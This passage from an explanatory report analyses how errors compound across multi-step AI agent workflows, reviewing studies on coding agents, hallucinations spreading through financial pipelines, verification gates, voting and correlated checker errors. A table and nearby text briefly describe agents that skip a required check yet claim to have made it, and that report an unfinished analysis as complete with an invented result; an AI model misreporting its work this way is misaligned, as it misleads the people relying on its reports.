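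Cuadron and Gupta also calculated how often each agent had its first failure at any given request. For Opus 5.5 the rate was about 2.8%, which predicts that 56.8% of chains would have no failures, and the measured figure was 55.7%. For all ten agents, the prediction was too high by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The close match supports the formula less than it seems to, because the failure rates were calculated from the same chains they were used to predict.

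The failure rates weren't constant either. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 3.3% over the first five requests to 6.7% over the last five. It should have fallen, because the easy chains survive longest and the chains varied greatly in difficulty. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed 46 of the chains and none completed another 44, whereas independent failures would have produced fewer than one of each. Since the rate rose anyway, something must have made later requests harder. Agents may have had more to break as earlier work accumulated, since breaking existing behavior was the most common kind of first failure.

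After an unnoticed failure, agents failed the next request much more often, partly because difficult requests come in clusters. To separate this clustering from the effect of the earlier mistake, Cuadron and Gupta had three agents attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% of the requests that followed its own unnoticed mistakes, but only 13.5% of the same requests when it started from correct code. For Kimi K3, the figures were 25.0% and 5.6%. The difference for Claude Fable 5 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

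These results support early gates, which the formula alone does not. On their own, agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. In another version of the experiment, the agent learned after each failed request that verification had failed, but not why, and had one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. When the repair succeeded, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened.

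In practice, a gate can fall far short of fixing 80% of errors. The experiment's hidden tests caught every failure they could detect, yet more than half of the mistakes survived the single repair attempt. The repairs also raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of chains in which working code broke. Telling the agent which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that it had failed. A useful gate between the extraction and computation steps would therefore report which figure is missing from the filing instead of just rejecting the batch.

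A model that reexamined disputed cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to the hidden test rather than the agent, usually because the test required something that the instructions did not. The agents' true record is probably somewhat better, then. Even so, DELEGATE-52's result for Python doesn't apply to software development in general, because models can rearrange Python code without losing any of it and still fail to extend a Python project through 20 requests.

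### Does the error rate rise or fall as the work goes on?

A model might become less accurate during a long task because the text it processes grows longer, or because that text contains the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two possible causes with a simple exercise. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the model had the facts and the plan, it only needed to carry out the steps.

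Most models were almost perfect at the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined, contrary to the assumption of a constant *p*.

Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. With a fully correct record, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but they became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce a likely continuation of the text before them, and a series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

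Earlier errors had little effect on models that reason before answering. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error per 10,000 additions if the errors were independent. The next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 432 numbers. Both models are now old, and nearly all leading models reason before they answer, so self-conditioning in this narrow form is probably less of a concern than it was in 2025.

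But reasoning did not protect the programming agents from their earlier mistakes. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code didn't help either, so the conversation history can't have been the main cause. The mistake was in the code they had to build on. Similarly, a model writing a financial report can disregard its own earlier answers, but it has to use the revenue figure from the extraction step.

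Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analyzed results from the research organization METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task took skilled people. Ord found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work fitted the results reasonably well. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the *p*ⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people one hour has a 25% chance of completing one that takes them two hours.

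Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of about 9 minutes, and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports somewhat less favorable results, with the measured task length for 80% success 4 to 6 times shorter than for 50%, whereas a constant risk would make it about 3 times shorter.

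In February 2026, Ord replaced the constant rate with a more flexible curve in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and it fitted METR's data better. Its parameter *k* is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant and below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for people was 0.37. With *k* at 0.6, the agent that has a 50% chance at Monday's work has a 35% chance of completing both days. But it does worse on short tasks than it would at a constant rate, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 3 seconds instead of 52. Another curve fits the data about as well but gives a task length roughly 20 times longer than those 3 seconds. As Ord acknowledges, nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

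A declining curve also doesn't prove that agents become safer as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed mathematically that the same curve can arise if the risk within each task is constant but some tasks are riskier than others, or even if the risk within every task is rising. Ord raised a version of this possibility in a 2025 footnote. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because each task has only one length.

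Zhao therefore gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on those steps. Longer lists of material in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. When Zhao kept the lists the same length, asking for more steps made little difference to one model but still lowered the other's accuracy. The task was artificial, but the result agrees with the effect of large documents and distractor files in DELEGATE-52. A model may do a step better if it receives only the material for that step.

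### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied that idea to an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model with 99% accuracy per move would have essentially no chance of completing it.

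Their system, MAKER, made every move a separate task and gave a model only the information needed for that move. It asked for the same move repeatedly and counted the answers as votes until one answer was ahead by *k* votes. It also threw out responses with warning signs such as a faulty format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that don't reason before answering.

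Voting works because random errors rarely agree. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99% and a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves. The chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error would still be only 34%. A required lead of four votes raises that chance to 99% and takes slightly more than four model calls per move. Each vote added to the required lead makes every step many times more reliable, so the number of model calls needed for a longer task grows much more slowly than the risk of error would without voting.

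How much majority voting helps depends heavily on the size of the step. Sinha and colleagues found that it only slightly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Each vote in that test covered a long series of additions, and if a series is long enough, most of the votes will be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues instead held a vote on each move, before an error could affect the next one.

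The method also needs conditions that the puzzle meets unusually well. Somebody must already know how to divide the task into steps. The right answer must be the most common one, since voting otherwise makes the wrong answer more certain. The errors must be largely independent, and Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that errors in real work often aren't. When two agents both failed in the same chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if the positions were unrelated.

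In the filing example, voting would remove an occasional misreading of the revenue figure. It wouldn't help if the instructions led the model to use one division's revenue every time instead of the whole company's. Voting would be harder when the model writes the report, because two good paragraphs seldom match word for word. The system would first have to decide whether they make the same claims.

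## What happens to a false statement as it passes from step to step?

The *pⁿ* formula treats each step as either right or wrong, but a false statement can change along the way. The next model may copy it, calculate with it, reword it, leave it out or correct it. Two studies from 2026 followed errors through chains of models and reported different results. In one, most of the false figures injected near the start were still in the final report, while in the other, a measure of hallucination fell by about a third. The results probably differ mainly because the later models in one study had more to compare a statement with, although the studies also measured different things.

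### From a wrong number to an explanation

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a workflow much like the filing example. A Researcher model extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each later model receives only the previous model's text, so the Reviewer never sees the filing.

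One example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, which is what the company spent making the products it sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher gives $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates an increase of 8.3%. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer then approves the report as well structured and soundly reasoned.

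An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. On the example's own numbers, then, costs fell by about 4%, and the report explains an increase that never happened. Correcting the wrong number would no longer be enough, because somebody would also have to remove the claim that costs rose and the reason given for it.

To measure how often errors get through, Singh and Pawar took 140 questions about company filings and altered 346 figures in the Researcher's answers. They moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They checked the text in two ways after every step. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a forensic auditor, looked for suspicious claims without seeing the right answers. A simple program compared the numbers with reference answers, supporting evidence and the Researcher's original text.

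| Text examined | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by number matching | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final text. Singh and Pawar conclude that each transformation makes an error harder to detect. A program can match a raw figure against the filing, but it has to recalculate a growth rate, and a phrase like "cost headwinds" contains no number. GPT-4o did not have the filing, so it could only judge whether a number was plausible, and $71.2 billion is a plausible cost for Boeing.

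Detection may have declined partly because some false figures were no longer in the text for a checker to catch. Singh and Pawar later ran the workflow with a different model and no checks, and recorded how many of the false figures remained. The share fell from 92.2% in the Analyst's text to 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report. If figures disappeared at a similar rate in the detection experiment, that alone could explain why detection fell after the Analyst's step. In that case, some of the 82 undetected errors had probably dropped out of the report.

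The earlier drop, between the Researcher's text and the Analyst's, is harder to explain this way, because nearly all the false figures were still there. Calculation may therefore hide errors more than any other step does. But number matching still caught 67.1% of the errors in the final text, slightly more than in the Writer's, so calculation doesn't destroy the evidence, although Singh and Pawar suggest it does.

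A report can also be wrong even if it omits the false figure. For example, the Writer might leave out the $71.2 billion but keep the 8.3% increase. Counting surviving figures misses such errors, so the study doesn't measure *m*, the average number of false statements that each original error becomes.

### Do gates work because they come early?

In the same later experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Singh and Pawar compared the unchecked workflow with one that had a single check after the Reviewer and another that had a gate after each of the first three steps. The checks were programs that compared numbers with reference values and allowed differences of up to 2%.

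| Result | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of injected errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a workflow verifies its figures at all. Their experiment can't show that, because the gates passed corrections to the next model, while the end check only detected errors and nothing in the workflow acted on them. Since the end check left every report unchanged, the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns must be variation between runs. A fair test of timing would have sent the errors found at the end back to the Writer, with the right figures, and then counted how many remained.

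The quality scores vary between runs too. Reports with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no check, although the check couldn't have improved them. The gated reports scored 0.51 points below the end-check reports but only 0.23 below the unchecked ones, so it's uncertain how much gating lowers quality. The grader also judged internal consistency without knowing the right figures, which favors a coherent report built on a false number.

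Even with gates, some loss of quality is likely because, as with the programming agents, errors were harder to repair than to find. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate intervened, the false figure was removed but the next model failed to supply the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value.

Singh and Pawar also use the gates to predict how many errors will survive. They subtract each gate's detection rate from 100% to get an escape probability, which is 24.6% for the gate after the Researcher, 48.3% for the one after the Analyst and 89.3% for the one after the Writer. Multiplying the three gives

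0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

or 10.6%, well short of the measured 16.2%. They attribute the gap to errors that the gates missed because a model had rounded or reformatted a number, for instance by writing "71.2B" for "$71.2 billion".

A bigger problem is that each detection rate is a share of all 346 errors, including those that were no longer in the text when it reached the gate. Singh and Pawar also report how many false figures remained before each gate, so the rates can be recalculated, assuming that the gates flagged only figures that were still present.

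| Gate after | False figures still present | Caught | Share of all 346 | Share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 335 | 261 | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 243 | 179 | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 85 | 37 | 10.7% | 44% |

Detection gets worse once the Writer turns the figures into prose, but the gate there still catches almost half of the false figures that reach it. The 89.3% therefore can't be why checking at the end fails, although Singh and Pawar claim it is.

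The later gates mostly caught errors that the first gate had already flagged and the next model had failed to fix, whereas multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each gate works on errors the earlier ones missed. Together, the three gates caught 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first gate alone, and missed 23.1%. Fewer than that reached the final report, probably because the Writer and Reviewer left some of those figures out anyway.

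Singh and Pawar recommend that a firm that can use only one gate put it after the Researcher. That gate found most of the errors, but finding them wasn't enough to remove them. Compared with the unchecked workflow, the share of false figures still present was 22 percentage points lower in the Analyst's text, 41 points lower in the Writer's and 44.5 points lower in the final report. About half of the benefit therefore appeared only after the second gate repeated the correction. A firm with a single gate should at least confirm that the next model uses the figure it is given.

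Even the 16.2% is probably optimistic for real workflows. The dollar errors were large, and the gates could compare them with reference values. A real gate would first have to find the right figure in the filing, and one with a 2% tolerance would let errors smaller than that through. Singh and Pawar did not test errors below 5%. They also did not test passing each figure along in a labeled field with a citation to the filing, which might prevent much of the problem.

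The models in the workflow, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also old, and current ones might flag more figures. But no model can work out the true $63.1 billion from a text that contains only $71.2 billion. The case for gates that can check the source still holds despite all these objections, and the three gates together took only about 0.9 seconds per run. The claim that timing matters more than checking remains untested.

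### Chains in which hallucination fell

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of models on ten general topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two models and half had three. Each model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The models made the errors themselves, and none were injected.

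In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The two-model chains improved less, from 0.413 to 0.345. Jamshidi and colleagues scored factual accuracy separately, and it fell slightly in the three-model chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

A score of 0.272 is the average rating over all the claims, so it doesn't mean that 27.2% of them were false. The scoring program splits an answer into single claims and rates each one in two ways. First, it measures how closely the claim resembles verified facts about the topic, with a penalty for resembling known kinds of hallucination. Then a language model estimates how likely the claim is to be fabricated, unsupported or contradictory. The program combines the two ratings, giving more weight to the verified facts when they match the answer closely.

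An answer can get a better (lower) score on this measure by becoming vaguer. Suppose the first model writes that the Western Roman Empire fell in 467, nine years too early, and the next changes this to "in the fifth century". The statement is now true but no longer gives the year. If the first model had correctly written 476, the same change would have removed the correct year, and the score might still have fallen because a vague claim looks less suspicious. Deleting a doubtful claim or adding several safe ones can also lower the average. Measuring similarity has the opposite weakness, because a sentence with the wrong year closely resembles the same sentence with the right one.

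Jamshidi and colleagues accept that later models may have dropped valid details or replaced specific statements with safer ones. They also traced what happened to individual claims from one answer to the next:

| Outcome | Share of claims traced |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still hallucinated | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| Correct claim distorted or removed | 3.8% |
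| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Correction was the most common outcome, so the score didn't fall only because statements became vaguer. But statements were weakened or deleted almost as often. The comparison with a single model that could consult retrieved documents shows the same trade-off. That model's hallucination score (0.352) was worse than that of the three-model chains, but its factual accuracy (0.815) was better, and a firm that needs complete and specific reports might prefer it.

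The order of the models could also explain the fall in scores. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 evidently always came first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always came third. Llama's answers may simply get better (lower) scores in any position. In a separate comparison of all six possible orders, GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it answered first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it answered last. Answering later therefore does seem to lower the score, by a little more than half of the drop in the main experiment. The rest probably reflects the choice of the last model.

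### Why errors persisted in one study and shrank in the other

The most visible difference between the financial workflow and the topic chains is what each model could read. In the financial workflow, a model saw only the text from the step before. In the topic chains, it saw the original prompt and every earlier answer, so it could restore what an earlier model had lost or garbled. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes similar evidence from MAS-FIRE, a study that deliberately introduced 15 kinds of fault into multi-agent systems. Letting agents share a pool of messages gave a 25% advantage against memory faults.

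Access to earlier text would not have exposed the error in the Boeing report, however. Singh and Pawar altered the figures immediately after the Researcher's step, so a Writer with the whole record would have found $71.2 billion in both the Researcher's text and the Analyst's. Seeing the mistake twice might even make it more convincing. To catch it, the Writer needed an independent source, such as the filing.

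In the topic chains, the models' own knowledge could fill that role. Many documents in a model's training data explain photosynthesis, so a second model can often recognize the first one's mistake about it without looking anything up. It is much less likely to remember a particular company's costs in a given year. Results from general knowledge questions therefore may not apply to work on private or obscure documents, which many firms want to automate.

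The instructions also differed. Each model in the topic chains rewrote the same answer, so every claim was open to revision. The Analyst and Writer had to produce something new from the previous text, and their task included accepting its figures. Only the Reviewer was assigned to check the work, and it could check only whether the report was internally consistent.

This explanation is an inference, because neither study changed the models' access to information while keeping everything else the same. Jamshidi and colleagues describe chains with injected errors, which would have been the closest comparison, but report no results for them. If the explanation is right, another reviewer in the filing example would help little unless that reviewer could open the filing.

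### What does a 17-fold amplification measure?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with several kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system combines their results at the end. In a centralized team, an orchestrator agent assigns the work and checks the results. The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. A summary with the same title on Google's research site (Kim and Liu, 2026) presents this amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

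Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, so the 17.2 figure can't be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent teams on 63.0%, and centralized teams on 53.7%, about the same as single agents. Even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often as a single agent. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another reason to reject that reading. If agents make errors independently and any one error spoils the result, a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as a single agent. The teams behind these figures had no more than four agents, so under those assumptions they could fail at most four times as often.

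The revised version of the paper calls the 17.2 a "trace-level" measure and distinguishes it from the ratio of failed tasks. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the text agents produced while working, to indicate how coordination failures compound. They calculated one value for each kind of team and applied it to all six benchmarks. On its own, the measure did not significantly predict how well a system performed. Using it as *m* in the formula for escaped errors would be a mistake.

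The same paper has more useful figures on factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more of them than single agents did. Teams whose members checked one another's work, through an orchestrator or by debate, made 22.7% fewer on average and 31.4% fewer on financial tasks. Even independent teams succeeded 57% more often than single agents on the financial benchmark, where agents could research revenue, costs and competitors separately, but they did far worse on a planning benchmark in which each action depended on the one before. Splitting work among agents doesn't necessarily multiply errors, but it works badly when each step needs the result of the last.

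Orchestrators were better at repairing omissions than numerical errors. Agents omitted information they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, and centralized teams reduced this to 8.3%. Numerical errors from rounding or converting units fell less, from a baseline of 20.9% to 24.1% down to 18.3%. An orchestrator can detect that one agent's work lacks something another agent found, but it can't detect from the text alone that a plausible number is wrong. Hybrid teams, which had an orchestrator but also let agents communicate with each other, made numerical errors in 26.4% of cases, slightly more often than single agents. Kim and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors spreading between agents.

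### Where in a step does an error begin?

In a single step, an agent reasons about what to do, takes an action such as calling a tool, receives a result and may then write a response. Badave and colleagues had people examine 225 complete records of industrial maintenance work, sort the hallucinations into five types and note where each began. A language model judged the same records separately. The table gives a hypothetical version of each type in the filing example.

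| Type | In the filing example | Where it most often began | Caught by the model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The tool returns $81.8 billion and the agent reports $94.2 billion | Response (40%) | 77% |
| Referential | The agent relies on a currency adjustment that no earlier step made | Reasoning (44%) | 18% |
| Logical | The agent concludes from correct figures that revenue fell | Action (44%) | 19% |
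| Procedural | The agent skips the comparison with the filing, or claims to have made it | Action (48%) | 82% |
| Scope | The extraction agent adds investment advice | No clear concentration | 67% |

Not all of these are hallucinations in the narrower sense. A scope error may be a true statement that was outside the agent's role to make. The types also overlap, and 48.7% of the records with hallucinations contained more than one type. The false report of anomalies in the chiller was both procedural and factual, because the agent treated an unfinished analysis as complete and then made up its result.

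The judge's low rates for referential and logical errors are based on only 17 and 21 cases. Its instructions may also have contributed to the low rate for referential errors, because they described these as mentions of entities, systems or tools that don't exist, while the formal definition also covers earlier results that never occurred. For example, an agent might rely on a currency adjustment that nobody made. The adjustment wouldn't look out of place in a financial workflow, so a judge would have to search the record of earlier steps to discover the error.

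A check that covers only an agent's final response will miss where many errors start. Only 4 of the 25 recorded locations of referential errors were in the response, and most of the others were in the reasoning or the action. To trace such an error, a firm needs to keep a record of each step, including the tool results.

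## Can automatic checks catch the errors?

Automatic checks catch most errors of some kinds, mainly when they can compare a claim with the right source. They do much worse when they have only the model's own text.

| Checker | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The source text | A real figure with the wrong label |
| Claim-by-claim checking | A source it can search | Near misses, and evidence the search didn't find |
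| A second model as judge | Another model, preferably with the source | Plausible errors, if it lacks the source |
| Repeated samples | Several answers from one model | Errors the model makes every time |
| Voting | Answers from several models | Errors the models share |

### Checking against a source

In the filing example, a program could look up every extracted figure in the filing. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes a strict version. The model must quote the passage that each figure came from, and a program searches the filing for the quotation. It tries an exact match first, then looks for the number alone, then for a passage that shares more than half of the quoted words. If all three attempts fail, later steps can't use the figure. A second test rejects a figure if the passage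 contains too few of the words in the model's label for that figure. This stops the model from attaching a real number to an invented measure.

Singh and Pawar found that matching works well while the figures are still raw, but finding a number in the source doesn't prove that the model has labelled it correctly. *LAVA* (2026), on auditing financial documents, gives the example of a document with no start date, where the system used the payment date instead. A simple search would pass that date because it appears in the document. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) points out that an invented figure can also match an unrelated number by chance.

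An automatic lookup would expose a cited legal rule that doesn't exist, but not a real rule that is wrong for the case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access and found that only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct.

Claim-by-claim checkers try to test the meaning as well. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents one for financial questions. The checker splits an answer into single claims, searches the filing for evidence and labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a calculated figure, such as growth of 20.8%, it identifies the formula the claim implies, fetches the inputs from the filing's tables and redoes the calculation.

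Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 1,200 answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It caught 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of its flags were correct. FActScore, a general-purpose claim checker, caught 79.3%, and 74.2% of its flags were correct. FinGround caught only 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the true value. About half of its false alarms came from hedged wording such as "approximately", and another 31% came from figures that companies later restated.

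The search step is a weak point too. In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts reported 27 hallucinations that FinGround had missed. More than half involved calculated figures whose inputs the search had failed to retrieve. The true number of misses may be higher, because the analysts could report only what they noticed. Long documents probably make misses more common. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark built from US company filings, detection got worse as the supplied text grew.

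### Judges and repeated samples

A second model can judge prose that a matching program can't, but its success depends on what it can check the prose against. Without the filing, Singh and Pawar's GPT-4o judge caught only about half of the altered figures in the final report. In the FinGround test, GPT-4o had the relevant evidence and caught 95.9% of hallucinated claims. The tests differ, and the second result may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, since Guo and colleagues elsewhere treat its labels as the reference answers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a firm should give the judge the source before paying for a better model.

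Some checkers need neither a source nor a second model. SelfCheckGPT has one model answer the same question several times. Invented details tend to change between answers while known facts recur, so disagreement suggests an error. In the FinGround test, it caught 76.5% of the hallucinated claims, and 69.4% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. It can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

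### CHARM and errors that spread

Repeated mistakes of that kind are common in workflows, where a model may reason correctly from a false input. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) introduces CHARM, a system that monitors an agent between steps instead of waiting for the final answer. It combines three signals, none weighted heavily enough to raise an alarm alone: whether the evidence supports the step's output, whether the meaning has drifted since the previous step, and whether the model's confidence has risen more than expected.

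The test used a GPT-4o agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia passages in several steps. The researchers injected errors into 1,500 runs, for example by replacing the best search result with a false one or deleting words such as "possibly". They measured false alarms on 500 to 600 clean runs (the paper gives inconsistent counts).

| Checker | Faulty runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
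|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its own answer | 12.8% | 14.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT on the final answer | 24.3% | 6.2% |
| RAGAS, a check on retrieved documents | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| CHARM | 89.4% | 5.3% |

In this test, self-review flagged clean runs slightly more often than faulty ones. SelfCheckGPT did far worse than it did in the FinGround test, probably because a model that starts from the same false document will give the same false answer each time.

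CHARM's 89.4% counts only errors it caught within one step of their being injected. It caught all of them if any alarm before the final output counts. That 100% is fairer to compare with the result of a small trial on 50 runs that had gone wrong on their own, in which CHARM flagged 38, or 76%. The other 12 errors first appeared when the agent assembled its final answer, a step CHARM doesn't monitor. The injected errors were also designed to be easier to spot. When the researchers added false documents that closely resembled the true one, detection on one set of runs fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%. The 89.4% is good evidence that monitoring between steps works better than checking only at the end, but a firm shouldn't expect the same rate on its own work.

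### Do two checkers catch more than one?

Suppose two checkers each catch 70% of errors, so each misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30% still escape and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

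both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. For the two checkers above, this comes to 9% plus 21% times *ρ*.

In Singh and Pawar's results, GPT-4o missed 28% of the altered figures straight after extraction, and number matching missed 8.1%. Both missed 2.3%, as expected if their errors were independent. In the final report, both missed 23.7%, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent, probably in part because some figures had dropped out of the text. A program that matches numbers and a model that judges plausibility work well together because they fail for different reasons.

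Two language models are less likely to complement each other in this way. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and the correlation between two models' mistakes averaged about 0.25. With that correlation, the two checkers above would miss about 14% of errors instead of 9%.

Using a second model from another developer doesn't help much. In one version of the test, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. In another version, it was higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The accuracy of each model mattered more, but accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes, according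 to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Even a different type of model may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors.

Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges, the panel is worth

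*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

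In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. No vote among those models could score above 94.8%, since a vote can only choose an answer that some model gave. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it rests on so few problems. Models that all fail a problem may still give different answers, and a firm could use that disagreement as a reason to send the problem to a person, but it would miss the error if the models all gave the same wrong answer.

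### Why most flags can be false alarms

A checker also has to leave correct statements alone, which is harder than it sounds when errors are rare. Suppose a workflow produces 10,000 statements and 2% of them are wrong. A checker with a 90% detection rate catches 180 of the 200 errors. If it also flags 5% of the 9,800 correct statements, it raises 490 false alarms. Only 180 of its 670 flags, or about 27%, are real errors. In general, the share of flags that are right is

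*ed* ÷ (*ed* + *f*(1 − *e*))

where *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct statements flagged. If 20% of the statements were wrong, the same checker's flags would be right 82% of the time.

A checker's benchmark results can therefore mislead people about how many false alarms they will have to review. Benchmarks usually contain many errors, and on one of them 92.7% of FinGround's flags were right. In the trial with analysts, its false-alarm rate was 6.1%. If that means it flags 6.1% of correct claims, only about 23% of its flags would be right in work where 2% of claims are wrong.

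Combining two checkers involves a tradeoff between catching more errors and raising fewer false alarms. Suppose two independent checkers each catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct statements. If a flag from either one counts, they catch 99% of errors, but only 17% of the flags are right. If both must agree, 87% of the flags are right, but they catch only 81% of errors. A firm might stop the workflow only when both agree and send the remaining flags to a person. The 87% figure also assumes that the checkers raise false alarms about different statements. It would be lower if, for example, both tended to wrongly flag statements containing "approximately".

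### Models over-trust too

In many workflows, another model acts on the checker's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* examined how models respond when such verdicts are wrong. The researchers took pairs of software functions, one with a security hole and one with the hole repaired, and gave models notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false warnings that an existing check was missing. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

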